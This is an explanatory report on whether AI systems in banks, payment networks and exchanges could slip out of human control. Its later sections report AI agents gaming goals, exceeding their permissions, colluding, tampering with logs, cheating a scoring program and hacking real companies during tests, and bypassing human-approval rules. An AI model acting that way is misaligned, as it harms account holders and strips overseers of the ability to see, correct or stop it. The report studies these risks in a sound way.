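# Loss of control over AI in banks and exchanges: account blocking, market manipulation and systemic risk

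## What is the scenario, and how are banks, payment systems and exchanges connected?

Loss of control over AI in finance is a hypothetical crisis in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems with wide authority over accounts, payments and trades keep acting after the people responsible can no longer direct, stop or correct them in time to prevent serious harm. No such crisis has happened. Authority here means whatever a system may do without a person's approval, such as freezing an account, sending a payment or placing an order. The two main harms are wrongful account blocking and market manipulation. Wrongful account blocking stops an account holder from using some or all of the money in the account. Market manipulation means trading or spreading information to create a false price or a false impression of supply or demand.

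The argument that one could happen, and could damage the world economy, consists of five claims:

1. Banks, payment companies and exchanges give AI systems wide authority over money and trades.
2. The people responsible lose control of one or more of those systems.
3. The systems block accounts on a large scale, or distort market prices.
4. The harm spreads from the institutions where it began to others.
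5. Nobody can stop or reverse it before the wider economy suffers.

None of the five necessarily leads to the next. Banks' software already declines card payments without anyone's approval, and few people would say the banks have lost control of it. People could lose control of an AI system that has no access to money. A bank's systems could lock out thousands of customers by mistake, and staff could fix the mistake within hours. Losses spread from bank to bank in 2008 without AI playing any significant part.

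The chance of the whole scenario is therefore the chance that institutions grant wide authority, times the chance that people lose control given that authority, and so on down the list. As an illustration, giving each of the five steps an 80% chance yields about 33% for the whole (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while giving each a 50% chance yields about 3%. But the steps share causes. For example, the speed of an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal rather than only returning a score or an answer, makes it both more attractive to a bank and harder to stop. Anyone who judges each step in isolation and then multiplies will therefore probably get too low a figure. The list also leaves out related routes to the same harm, such as a crash in which every trading system did exactly what its owner wanted.

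Official bodies now raise parts of this scenario. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the scientific committee that advises the EU's systemic risk watchdog, lists loss of human control as a potential feature of AI, not an existing one. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a November 2026 speech that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, as CNA reported. American regulators have begun to ask banks how they would shut down autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources in the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). This modest evidence shows that officials take the concern seriously, but it doesn't establish that the concern is right.

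A fall in the shares of AI companies is a different risk from loss of control over AI, although contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report raised it under the heading of AI. An attack by people who use AI as a tool is also a different risk, unless the AI escapes their control.

### A card payment, from the till to the central bank

Money in a bank account is a record of debt. A balance of £500 means that the bank owes its customer £500 and has promised to pay it on demand, either in cash or by sending it to someone else. When the bank blocks the account, it suspends that promise, so the customer cannot spend the money even though the bank still owes it. When one customer pays another at the same bank, the bank lowers one balance and raises the other. When they use different banks, both banks must update their records, and the payer's bank now owes money to the payee's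 bank.

Suppose a customer in London pays £4 for a coffee with a Visa debit card. The payment goes through the four stages that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand describes in its guide for the public: instruction, authorisation, clearing and settlement.

According to the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work*, the instruction starts at the shop's card reader, which sends the amount and card details to the acquirer, the firm that handles card payments for the shop. The acquirer passes them through the card network, here Visa, to the issuer, which is the customer's bank.

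The issuer decides whether to authorise the payment. Its software checks whether the account holds enough money. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, it also checks the card's status and the bank's own risk rules, then sends a yes or a no back along much the same chain. If the answer is yes, it usually places a hold on the £4, which immediately reduces the customer's spendable balance. The shopkeeper hands over the coffee before any money has moved between the banks, because under the card scheme's rules the issuer has guaranteed the payment to the acquirer.

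Clearing means working out who owes what to whom. The shop's terminal sends the day's sales in one batch. Thousands of customers and shops use the same few banks, so most of the debts between those banks cancel out. If bank A's customers have spent £10 million in shops that bank B serves, and bank B's customers have spent £9 million in shops that bank A serves, a single transfer of £1 million from A to B covers all £19 million of purchases.

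Settlement is the payment of the amounts still owed. According to the Bank of England's *How do card payments work?*, Visa tells the central bank once a day how much the customers' banks owe the card reader providers (acquirers), and the central bank moves the money between the accounts that banks keep with it. The acquirer pays the shop, less its fees.

Software makes nearly all of the decisions on this route. The acquirer's system can refuse to forward a sale or hold back a shop's takings. The network can reject the message. The issuer can decline a single payment or block the account, which also stops every later payment. There are too many payments for staff to do this by hand. According to the European Central Bank's *Report on card schemes and processors*, people and businesses in the EU made about 70 billion card payments in 2023, some 2,200 a second on average. Card payments made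 up 54% of all non-cash payments. The route is the same whether a short list of fixed rules or an AI model makes the decision, and shop staff and customers cannot tell which one did.

### Wages, rents and house purchases

Larger and more regular sums travel through interbank payment systems, which banks share to send transfers directly to one another. Britain has several. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Who we regulate*, businesses use Bacs to pay wages and households use it to pay bills by direct debit, while CHAPS handles house purchases and high-value payments between financial firms. Everyday transfers between people mostly use a third system, Faster Payments.

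*How do bank payments work* (2016), an explainer by the British bank Monzo, follows a £50 payment from one friend to another through Faster Payments. The sender's bank places a hold on the £50 and sends a message through VocaLink, the company that relays it between the banks. The receiving bank credits the friend's account and sends back an acknowledgement. The sender's bank releases the hold and deducts the £50 from the balance only after it receives the acknowledgement. In 2016 this took seconds if both banks had modern systems, but could take hours with old ones. Either bank can stop the payment, the first by not sending the message and the second by not crediting the account. The customers' balances change first, and the banks later add up what they owe one another and pay the difference, an arrangement called deferred net settlement.

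CHAPS instead uses real-time gross settlement, which settles each payment individually, in full and immediately across the banks' accounts at the central bank. The trade publication Electronic Payments International describes the result as "final and risk-free settlement". Net settlement lets banks keep less money available, but it leaves them in debt to each other for hours, and if one fails during that time, the others may not get their money. Gross settlement removes this debt between banks, but each bank must have the full amount available when it pays.

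A bank is liquid if it has the money available to pay what is due now, and solvent if it owns more than it owes. It can easily be solvent without being liquid. Suppose a bank owns £100 billion, mostly in mortgages that borrowers will repay over 25 years, and owes £92 billion, mostly to depositors who may ask for their money today. It is solvent, with £8 billion to spare. But if it keeps only £10 billion available for payments and depositors want to move £15 billion this afternoon, it cannot pay them all. It can borrow, perhaps from the central bank, or sell some of the mortgages in a hurry. Any loss on a hurried sale comes out of the £8 billion, so a shortage of liquidity can become insolvency within days. Depositors who suspect this have good reason to withdraw their money before others do, which is how a bank run happens.

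The same distinction between liquidity and solvency applies to a bakery or a hospital. Wrongly blocking a firm's account first damages its liquidity. The firm is as rich as it was the day before, but it cannot pay its staff.

### A share trade, from the order to the register

Suppose an investor in New York opens a broker's app and orders 100 shares at no more than $50 each. The broker's software checks that the account holds $5,000 and that the order falls within the broker's limits, and can reject the order if either check fails. It then chooses where to send the order. That may be an exchange or, as with many small orders in the United States, a wholesale dealer that fills it directly.

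An exchange is a market with a common list of orders. Its central program, the matching engine, stores offers to buy and sell and pairs them when their prices meet. Orders with the best price generally go first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest goes first. On a busy market, matching takes well under a thousandth of a second. The exchange's software can refuse an order whose price is too far from the last trade, and it can halt trading in one share or in all of them, but otherwise it executes the orders it matches.

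The match creates a contract but does not itself move money or shares. It also produces a price, which goes out at once to everyone watching the market. Other traders, pension funds and lenders act on that price, whereas the price of the coffee concerns only the customer, the shop and their banks. A false share price can therefore mislead people who had no part in the trade, while a wrongly blocked card directly harms one customer.

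The trade then goes to a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade if one of them fails. For American shares this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation. The buyer's broker and the seller's broker each have a contract with the clearing house instead of with each other, so neither needs to know whether the other is sound. The clearing house offsets each broker's purchases against its sales, much as Visa does with card payments. To protect itself, it requires collateral, known as margin, to cover the cost of replacing a failed member's trades. Software calculates the margin, and when prices swing the clearing house can demand more at short notice. Solvent brokers and banks may then have to find a lot of cash in a few hours.

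Trades settle after one business day in the United States and two in the EU, where the authorities plan to move to one day in October 2027. A central securities depository, which keeps the master record of who holds which shares, moves the shares from the seller's broker to the buyer's broker only if the payment is made at the same time. The broker then updates its own record for the customer. Unlike a bank deposit, which is a debt of the bank, an investor's shares are not a debt of the broker. But the investor depends on the broker much as a depositor depends on the bank, and cannot sell if the broker's software rejects the order.

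Clearing houses, depositories and interbank payment systems make up what regulators call financial market infrastructure, the shared systems that clear and settle payments, securities and derivatives.

People's chances to step in vary widely along this route. An order is matched too quickly for anyone to think about it first. At least a night then passes before settlement, during which a broker can find a mistake and an exchange may cancel a plainly erroneous trade. After settlement, correcting a mistake becomes a legal matter.

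### The point of no return

Settlement finality is the legal point after which nobody can undo a payment or transfer. The EU wrote it into law with the Settlement Finality Directive of 1998. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the directive aimed to reduce legal and systemic risks in payment and securities settlement systems.

Lawmakers were worried about a bank failure. Suppose a bank collapses at three in the afternoon, and the official winding it up asks a court to take back the payments it made that morning. The banks that received the money have already paid it on to others, so each of them would be short, and so would some of the people they had paid. Under the directive, an order that entered a protected system before the insolvency proceedings opened stands, whatever happens to the sender afterwards.

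So finality makes the system safer when a bank fails, but it also makes it harder for victims of wrong payments to get their money back. If a bank's AI agent sends money by mistake, the bank cannot reverse the payment through the system once it has settled. The recipient has to send the money back in a new payment, and may refuse or have already spent it. Cardholders have better protection because they can dispute a purchase and have the card scheme recover the money from the shop's side, but this is also a new transfer and leaves the original settlement unchanged.

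A wrongful block, by contrast, moves no money, so the bank has nothing to recover and can in principle release every account with one instruction. But it cannot undo a missed deadline for a rent or margin payment. The claim that nobody could reverse the damage in time therefore means that completed payments and trades could not be undone in time, or that blocked accounts could not be released before payments were due.

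### Why a financial system is more than its firms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole. It defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy of the EU, or of one or more member states, and the functioning of the EU's internal market. The real economy is the production of goods and services. The 2010 wording did not mention individual member states. Lawmakers added them in 2019, so a disruption that seriously harms one country's economy now clearly counts.

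The definition allows any cause, so a fault in an AI program can qualify just as a wave of bad loans can. But the effect must be severe enough to disrupt the wider economy. A bank can lose billions, or lock out all its customers for a day, without creating a systemic event if the economy around it keeps working.

Scholars have defined systemic risk in other ways. Hacker and colleagues trace the history and give two much-cited alternatives. Kaufman and Scott define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Schwarcz defines it as the risk of an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. These definitions usually cover the same disasters, but they could give different answers if an AI blocked accounts. A week without card payments across a whole country would be a breakdown of a system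 and would surely harm the real economy, yet it need not begin with a financial firm losing money and passing the loss along. The EU definition handles that case better than Schwarcz's does, and this report uses it from here on.

The recitals of the EU regulation, the opening paragraphs that give its reasons, explain why finance should be treated as more than a collection of firms. According to them, the 2008 crisis showed that supervision "failed to anticipate adverse macro-prudential developments", meaning dangers that build up across the system while each supervisor looks at its own firms. The recitals also take up a conclusion of the 2009 de Larosière report, the expert review behind the reform. It held that supervisors of individual firms can keep the system stable only if they take account of the whole, and that system-wide oversight is useful only if it changes in some way how those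 firms are supervised.

In a payment system, a bank that is worried about its liquidity may prudently wait for other banks to pay what they owe before it sends its own payments. If every bank does this, no payments move, even though all the banks are solvent and none has broken a rule. An inspector who examined the banks one at a time would find nothing wrong. Testing AI systems one at a time would miss the same kind of problem if each system were following a sensible instruction.

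According to the recitals, how much the failure of one part affects the rest depends mainly on its size (the volume of services it provides), its substitutability (how far other parts could provide the same services if it failed) and its interconnectedness (the extent of its links with them). The institutions that handled the coffee and the shares differ widely in these respects. A mid-sized broker is replaceable, because its customers can open accounts elsewhere with some trouble. The clearing house has links to every large broker in the market. The European Central Bank found that international card schemes carried about 61% of card payments within the euro area in 2022, and that 13 euro area countries relied on them entirely because they had no national scheme. It also counted some 80 processing companies in the EU, only four of which were large operators active across several countries.

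The European Central Bank collected those figures because it worries about Europe's dependence on foreign owners, not about AI, and it had no market shares for the processors. The figures do not measure how many payments would stop if one network or processor failed, or how fast shops and banks could switch to another. Switching would be hardest in the 13 countries with no national card scheme, where shops would need cash or bank transfers if customers could not pay by international card.

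## How much authority do AI systems have over accounts, payments and trades today?

The scenario's first claim, that institutions give AI systems wide authority over money and trades, is hard to judge while "authority" covers everything from a suggestion on a screen to a payment that has already gone. Suppose a bank's software picks out a £3,000 transfer as a likely fraud. The bank could have given it any of five levels of authority:

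1. Advise. The software shows a score to a member of staff, who decides what to do and does it.
2. Act after approval. It prepares a block on the payment, and a member of staff has to confirm it.
3. Act unless a person objects. It tells staff that it will block the payment in ten minutes, and does so if nobody stops it.
4. Act within limits. It blocks the payment at once. People set the limits beforehand, for example that it may stop single payments under £10,000 but may not close an account.
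5. Act and change its own limits. It blocks the payment, and it can also raise the £10,000 ceiling or give itself the power to close accounts.

A system's place on this ladder depends on what it is allowed to do, not on how capable it is. A one-line rule that refuses every payment above £10,000 acts within limits, while even the most capable chatbot only advises if it can do nothing but answer staff questions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) draws a similar boundary. A simple script that can move assets may count as a financial agent, whereas a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create any obligation does not.

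Two systems on the same rung can still differ enormously. A program limited to £100 per payment can send £1 million in 10,000 payments if nothing limits how many it makes. Requiring a person's approval may also add little control. An analyst who has to confirm 400 blocks in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably accept whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

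### What banks and trading firms let software do

Software can refuse card payments within limits set by bank staff. A fraud model typically scores each payment, and the bank's system declines the payment if its score passes a threshold that staff chose. Software had this authority before modern AI. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) describes how banks first used written rules to detect fraud and later adopted machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past data. Replacing the rules with a learned model doesn't change the software's authority to refuse a payment, but staff find it harder to explain why the model refused one payment or to predict which it will refuse next.

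Software that screens for money laundering mostly advises. It flags a pattern of transfers, and an analyst decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. Software has more authority over account freezes. It can often put a temporary hold on an account, and staff decide later whether to lift the hold or close the account. The software acts alone only for the first hours or days, but that may be long enough for a customer to miss a rent payment. Banks publish little about how many freezes begin without a person's approval, an important gap because wrongful blocking is one of the two main harms in the scenario.

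How much authority software has over credit depends largely on the sum. It often accepts or refuses a credit card application within seconds, while for a large business loan it more often gives a score to a loan officer. A wrong refusal can do real harm, but it doesn't take away money the applicant already has.

In trading, software has wide authority over how to buy and sell. A fund manager who decides to sell a million shares usually hands the order to an execution program, which splits it into many small orders over the day, within limits on price and volume. High-frequency trading firms also let programs choose what to buy and sell, often in a fraction of a second. Aldasoro and colleagues say autonomous systems were adopted early for this work because the programs receive quick feedback on their decisions and the data are plentiful and already digital.

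People still mostly decide what to own for months or years, a choice that gives much slower feedback. Robo-advisers are an exception, since they allocate clients' savings automatically, within rules about which investments suit which client. Newer systems have less authority. According to Infobae, Barr said in his November 2026 speech that he knew of nobody yet using generative AI, which produces text or code, to trade autonomously on a large scale.

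A bank's treasury department makes sure the bank can pay what is due each day. Software can advise the department by forecasting those payments and suggesting how much to borrow. Gong lists autonomous treasury management among the applications of AI agents, but as part of a field that is only emerging. A treasury agent's mistake could leave a solvent bank short of cash the same afternoon, so even a small increase in the software's authority would matter a lot here.

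Banks have begun to use AI agents in several of these jobs. TechCentral (2026) lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* adds payment workflows at major banks. But an agent in a fraud team may only collect evidence for an analyst, so it is hard to tell how much authority an agent has from the department that uses it.

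Few institutions would knowingly let an AI system change its own limits, but poor design could give it that power. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested AI models on digital wallets from Circle, a company that issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Nine in ten of the models could raise their own spending limits without anyone's consent, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*. The test shows that a spending limit gives little protection if the AI can change it, but it is weak evidence about banks, which can keep payment limits in a separate system that the AI cannot edit.

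### What the surveys count

A June 2026 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, drew on a survey of AI agents in finance. TechCentral reported that 52% of respondents from the financial sector were using or piloting agents. 29% were running pilots, and 23% had gone beyond trials ("scaling or transforming").

The survey comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Digital Today, and had 628 respondents across 151 countries, according to FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases*. They included 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 149 traditional institutions. Another 130 were regulators, according to Retail Banker International. If all 352 firms answered the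 question about agents, 23% is about 80 firms. The percentage counts each firm equally, regardless of its size.

The figure also covers any kind of task. A firm counts as "active" whether its agent drafts memos for the compliance department or sends payments, and SME Finance Forum's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes current AI use as mainly internal operations. However, the survey closed in January 2026, and agents have improved a lot since then, so the true share is probably higher now.

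Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech on 1 October 2026 that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks, broadly the largest ones, use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times. She also cited a 2026 survey of asset managers in which only 5% reported letting AI recommend investments or trade with full or partial autonomy. ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that she acknowledged this share could rise. The share that lets AI trade alone may be lower than 5%, because the survey category also covers AI that only makes recommendations to a human manager.

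In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how British financial firms treat customers and markets, came closer to measuring AI's authority by asking UK firms about their individual uses of it. Gong reports that 75% of firms used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. Of the reported uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. These automation figures count each use equally, so a fraud model that judges every card payment at a large bank counts the same as a program that sorts mail. The survey is also two years old, and the field changes quickly.

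These surveys measure different technologies in different kinds of firm, and most of them measure use rather than authority, so one bank could fit all of these numbers. Suppose a bank summarises documents with generative AI, tries out an agent in its IT department, uses an older fraud model to refuse card payments, and lets no AI choose investments. It would count among Lagarde's nine in ten banks and the 52% that are active with agents, and its fraud model would count among the uses with automated decision-making. But its investment arm would answer "no" to the question that produced the 5%.

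None of them measures how much money software can move, or how many accounts it can block, without a person's approval, although the loss-of-control scenario depends on those figures.

### Customers who bring their own agents

A customer can also give an AI agent authority over an account without any decision by the bank, by sharing a password and asking the agent to manage the household's cash. As the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains, the bank's systems cannot then tell the agent from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, and its only limits are those the bank set with a human customer in mind. There is also no separate record of what the agent did.

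According to Infobae, Barr said in November that large banks already see AI assistants trying to carry out transactions in customers' accounts when the bank can confirm neither that the assistant is genuine nor that the customer agreed. He named no banks and gave no count. Charles Schwab, an American broker, says that 10 to 20 times a week it blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money. That is a small number for a firm with millions of clients, but it covers only the attempts that Schwab noticed and excludes any agent that passed for the customer.

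In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Schwab said that they do not let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials, though customers can still share information such as balances through read-only connections. Wells Fargo's new terms, by contrast, allow agents at the customer's own risk, treat everything an agent does as authorised and disclaim any duty to monitor it.

Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that Meta's Muse and other personal assistants can now buy things with a customer's card, and that cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup work with such agents if the customer allows it. All three banks restrict agents' access to deposit accounts. The distinction makes sense because a card lets an agent spend up to a limit on purchases that the customer can dispute, while a login may let it empty the account. JPMorgan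 has moved to block agents from using its cards too. Executives at other large banks told reporters that detecting and blocking AI bots ranges from difficult to impossible.

The number of card payments by agents is still small, Mint reports. Larger figures often measure something other than payments by agents. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, predicted that AI would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in online sales during the Cyber Week of 2026, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. That total would presumably include a purchase by a shopper who asks a chatbot to compare two kettles and then buys one without its help.

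AI agents make large numbers of payments on crypto networks, where a program can control a wallet without opening a bank account. BTC-ECHO, citing the analysis firm Chainalysis, reports that AI systems have started more than 138 million transactions over x402, a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models.

British regulators have welcomed personal AI agents in principle but have warned about fraud and misleading recommendations. Consumers seem less keen. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a survey in which 66% of respondents trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

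To check an agent's permission, a bank has to establish whether it is dealing with an agent, whether the customer authorised that agent, and whether the customer wanted this particular payment. The last is the hardest to establish. Suppose a customer asks for running shoes under $80 and the agent pays $140. The card is valid and the customer did authorise the agent. The bank can see the $140 payment but has no record of the $80 limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that bankers discussed this problem at an industry conference in November.

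Visa and other card networks are building systems to identify agents and record what they may do, according to Digiday. Meta is developing a protocol that would let an agent identify itself to a company. Knowing that an agent is present helps, but the bank would still need the customer's instructions in a form its systems can check against the payment. Barr wants explicit consent for each specific action. Agents would then go back to acting only after approval, and would lose much of their appeal to customers who want an assistant so that they don't have to confirm every step.

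### How far the first claim holds, and what pushes authority up the ladder

The first claim is true of narrow systems today. Software refuses payments, blocks accounts and places orders without human approval, and has done some of this for decades. The claim is much weaker for AI agents that can plan. Institutions seem to use these agents mostly for internal work, often in trials, while customers' agents have wide authority over a small number of accounts. The difference matters because a faulty fraud model could wrongly refuse a million cards, but it cannot devise a new way of moving money. A capable agent might be able to, but few institutions have yet given one the necessary permission.

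Several incentives are likely to change that, and speed is probably the strongest. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers, which must reach the payee within ten seconds. No analyst can review a suspicious payment in that time, so software must either stop it or let it through.

Delay is a bigger obstacle than cost to having people review card payments. If software flagged one in a thousand of the EU's 70 billion card payments a year and each took five minutes to review, the work would need about 3,500 full-time staff across the EU. Banks could afford that, but they can't keep customers waiting at the till for five minutes.

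Liability for fraud pushes in the same direction. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. Suppose a missed £2,000 scam costs the sending bank £1,000, and a wrongly stopped payment costs it £10 in staff time. A bank weighing only these costs would stop every payment with more than about a 1% chance of being a scam, even though about 99 in 100 of the payments just above that threshold would be honest. Complaints and lost customers raise the cost of a wrong block, but the bank still has good reason to let its software stop suspicious payments before anyone investigates them.

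Banks also worry about falling behind their competitors. In its final guidance of October 2026, the Financial Stability Board calls for closer human oversight of agents in high-risk uses but also warns of "the risks of not adopting AI such as reduced competitiveness", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

A bank that expects to pay for mistakes made by a customer's AI agent has reason to keep the agent out, but it has less reason to watch what the agent does if it has shifted the cost to the customer, as Wells Fargo tries to do in its terms. American law has not settled who should pay. In November, a Treasury nominee declined to take a position when a senator asked who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

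Banks also have a commercial motive for blocking these agents. The National Law Review cites a warning that agents could move money out of current accounts that pay about 0.1% a year into alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. Moving $10,000 from 0.1% to 4% would earn a customer an extra $390 a year, much of it at the bank's expense. Customers therefore have a reason to give agents authority even where their banks object. A pending US rule on access to financial data could give banks a reason to let in more agents, if it allows them to charge for access through an approved connection.

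## How could the people in charge lose control of such a system?

A bank that gives software wide authority still controls it as long as staff can see what it is doing and correct it before its mistakes do serious harm. The scenario's second claim is that staff lose this ability.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without an AI resisting them or gaining control itself. For example, a bank that wants to pay its customers' bills on time loses some control if a faulty program prevents this, even if the program has no goals of its own.

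### What control consists of

Take an AI agent that freezes accounts it rates as likely to belong to fraudsters. The bank's staff need four things to control it, and they can lack any one of them while having the other three:

1. Knowing what it does. Staff could change or stop the agent within minutes, but their screens show only that fraud losses are falling, so nobody notices that it is freezing honest customers.
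2. Being able to change it. Staff can see that the agent wrongly freezes people who earn their wages in cash, and they could switch it off. But they cannot make it treat these customers properly, because the supplier needs three weeks to retrain the model.
3. Being able to stop it. Staff can see the fault and adjust how the agent scores accounts, but nobody at the bank can halt it, because it runs on the supplier's computers.
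4. Doing so in time. Staff can see, correct and stop the agent, but they need four hours to find the fault and get a manager's approval, and some customers' rent was due after two.

Chin and colleagues divide control differently, but their account helps explain why these abilities matter. They describe a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which staff sense by watching the agent and intervene by changing or stopping it. Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), holds that a controller needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances its surroundings produce, including frequent ones. Time therefore matters, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot keep a room warm, however powerful the heating. The goals of a system's parts must also fit the goals of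 the whole, and an agent whose goal fits the bank's will seldom need stopping.

Whether a system is under control also depends on who is trying to control it and for what purpose. For example, a broker may lose control of its own orders while the exchange keeps control of the market.

With AI agents, knowing is probably the hardest of the four. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user sets an agent's goal but the agent works out the means, so a bank cannot list in advance everything its agent might do. Staff can ask the agent afterwards why it froze an account, but a plausible answer may not match how the model reached its decision. Knowledge is also split between companies. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses.

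### A badly specified goal, pursued too well

Organisations often set goals in terms of something they can measure, which rarely captures everything they want. Chin and colleagues give the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded staff for the number of extra accounts customers opened. Staff responded by setting up numerous fake accounts, which raised the number but damaged the business.

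An AI agent could meet a bank's target for reducing fraud by freezing honest customers' accounts. Suppose a bank tells an agent to minimise fraud on accounts less than three months old. The bank has 200,000 such accounts, and fraudsters opened 1,000 of them. If the agent freezes all 200,000, fraud on new accounts falls to zero, but 199,000 honest customers lose access to their money. The agent has done what the bank asked, and staff who check only fraud losses would think it had succeeded completely.

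A real bank would discover this quickly because angry customers would call. A milder version could last much longer. If the agent froze only 3% of new accounts, and most of them belonged to recent immigrants, staff might mistake the freezes for good fraud detection. Something similar happened outside banking. Between 2013 and 2019, according to Chin and colleagues, the Netherlands used AI to flag "high-risk" benefit applicants, and thousands of families were wrongly accused of fraud. The system presumably gave more weight to features linked to nationality and income patterns. Its mistakes were probably hard to spot because wrongly flagged families looked much like the cases it was supposed to find.

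### Action outside the authorised scope

An agent can also do something that nobody authorised, sometimes because its permissions are broader than anyone intended. In December 2025 Kiro, an AI agent at Amazon's cloud computing business, deleted and rewrote an entire software environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues say the agent had inadvertently been given the authority to do this.

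A bank could give an AI agent more authority than it intended. Suppose the bank sets up an agent to list suspicious accounts for an analyst, and copies the analyst's permissions to save time. The analyst can freeze accounts, so the agent can too, and overnight it freezes 5,000 of them. The agent has gone from advising to acting, although no manager decided that it should.

In other cases agents have gone beyond limits that people deliberately set. In the best-documented example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from the AI safety group Redwood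 Research. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

Greenblatt's summary (2026), published under the same title, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had put in separate test environments exchanged messages on an unauthorised board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them cooperated in the attack, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*.

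Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. If so, the incident combined two of the routes. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued the score instead and went far outside the test to do it.

OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. Știrile ProTV reports that employees had noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour weeks before the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. A bank would presumably trace a wave of frozen accounts faster, since the accounts are its own, but it would have only hours to do so.

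At the end of July, Anthropic, another AI developer, said that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, the British government's AI Security Institute found what it called a "serious incident", in which models from both companies hacked real people during a security test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions in these incidents. AI companies responded by tightening restrictions on their agents, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

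These incidents show that capable agents can exceed their scope even at companies that specialise in AI. They are weaker evidence about banks, because the agents were taking hacking tests, whereas a bank would ask its agent to match invoices or review transfers. Nobody has fully established the causes yet. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without an answer, it is hard to say how likely the same models would be to exceed their scope in a bank's payments department.

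The Loss of Control Observatory, which a London think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with British government funding, collects evidence from everyday use of AI. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Many of these are much less serious than a hacking campaign. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list so that its user could have the place. But the Observatory has also recorded AI systems bypassing rules that required a person's approval, the kind of rules banks rely on to limit their own agents.

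In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts on the social network X that contained screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They scored the evidence in each post out of nine and counted an incident if it scored at least five. An action against the user's wishes can count as an incident even without deception. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they found 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts.

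The Observatory can count an incident only if somebody notices it, recognises its importance and posts it publicly, so its staff think the true number is higher. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over those six months, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so publicity alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But growing use of agents might explain much of it. Most of the people who reported incidents in 2026 were software developers, and bank employees have good reasons not to post screenshots of internal systems on X, so the counts are weak evidence about finance.

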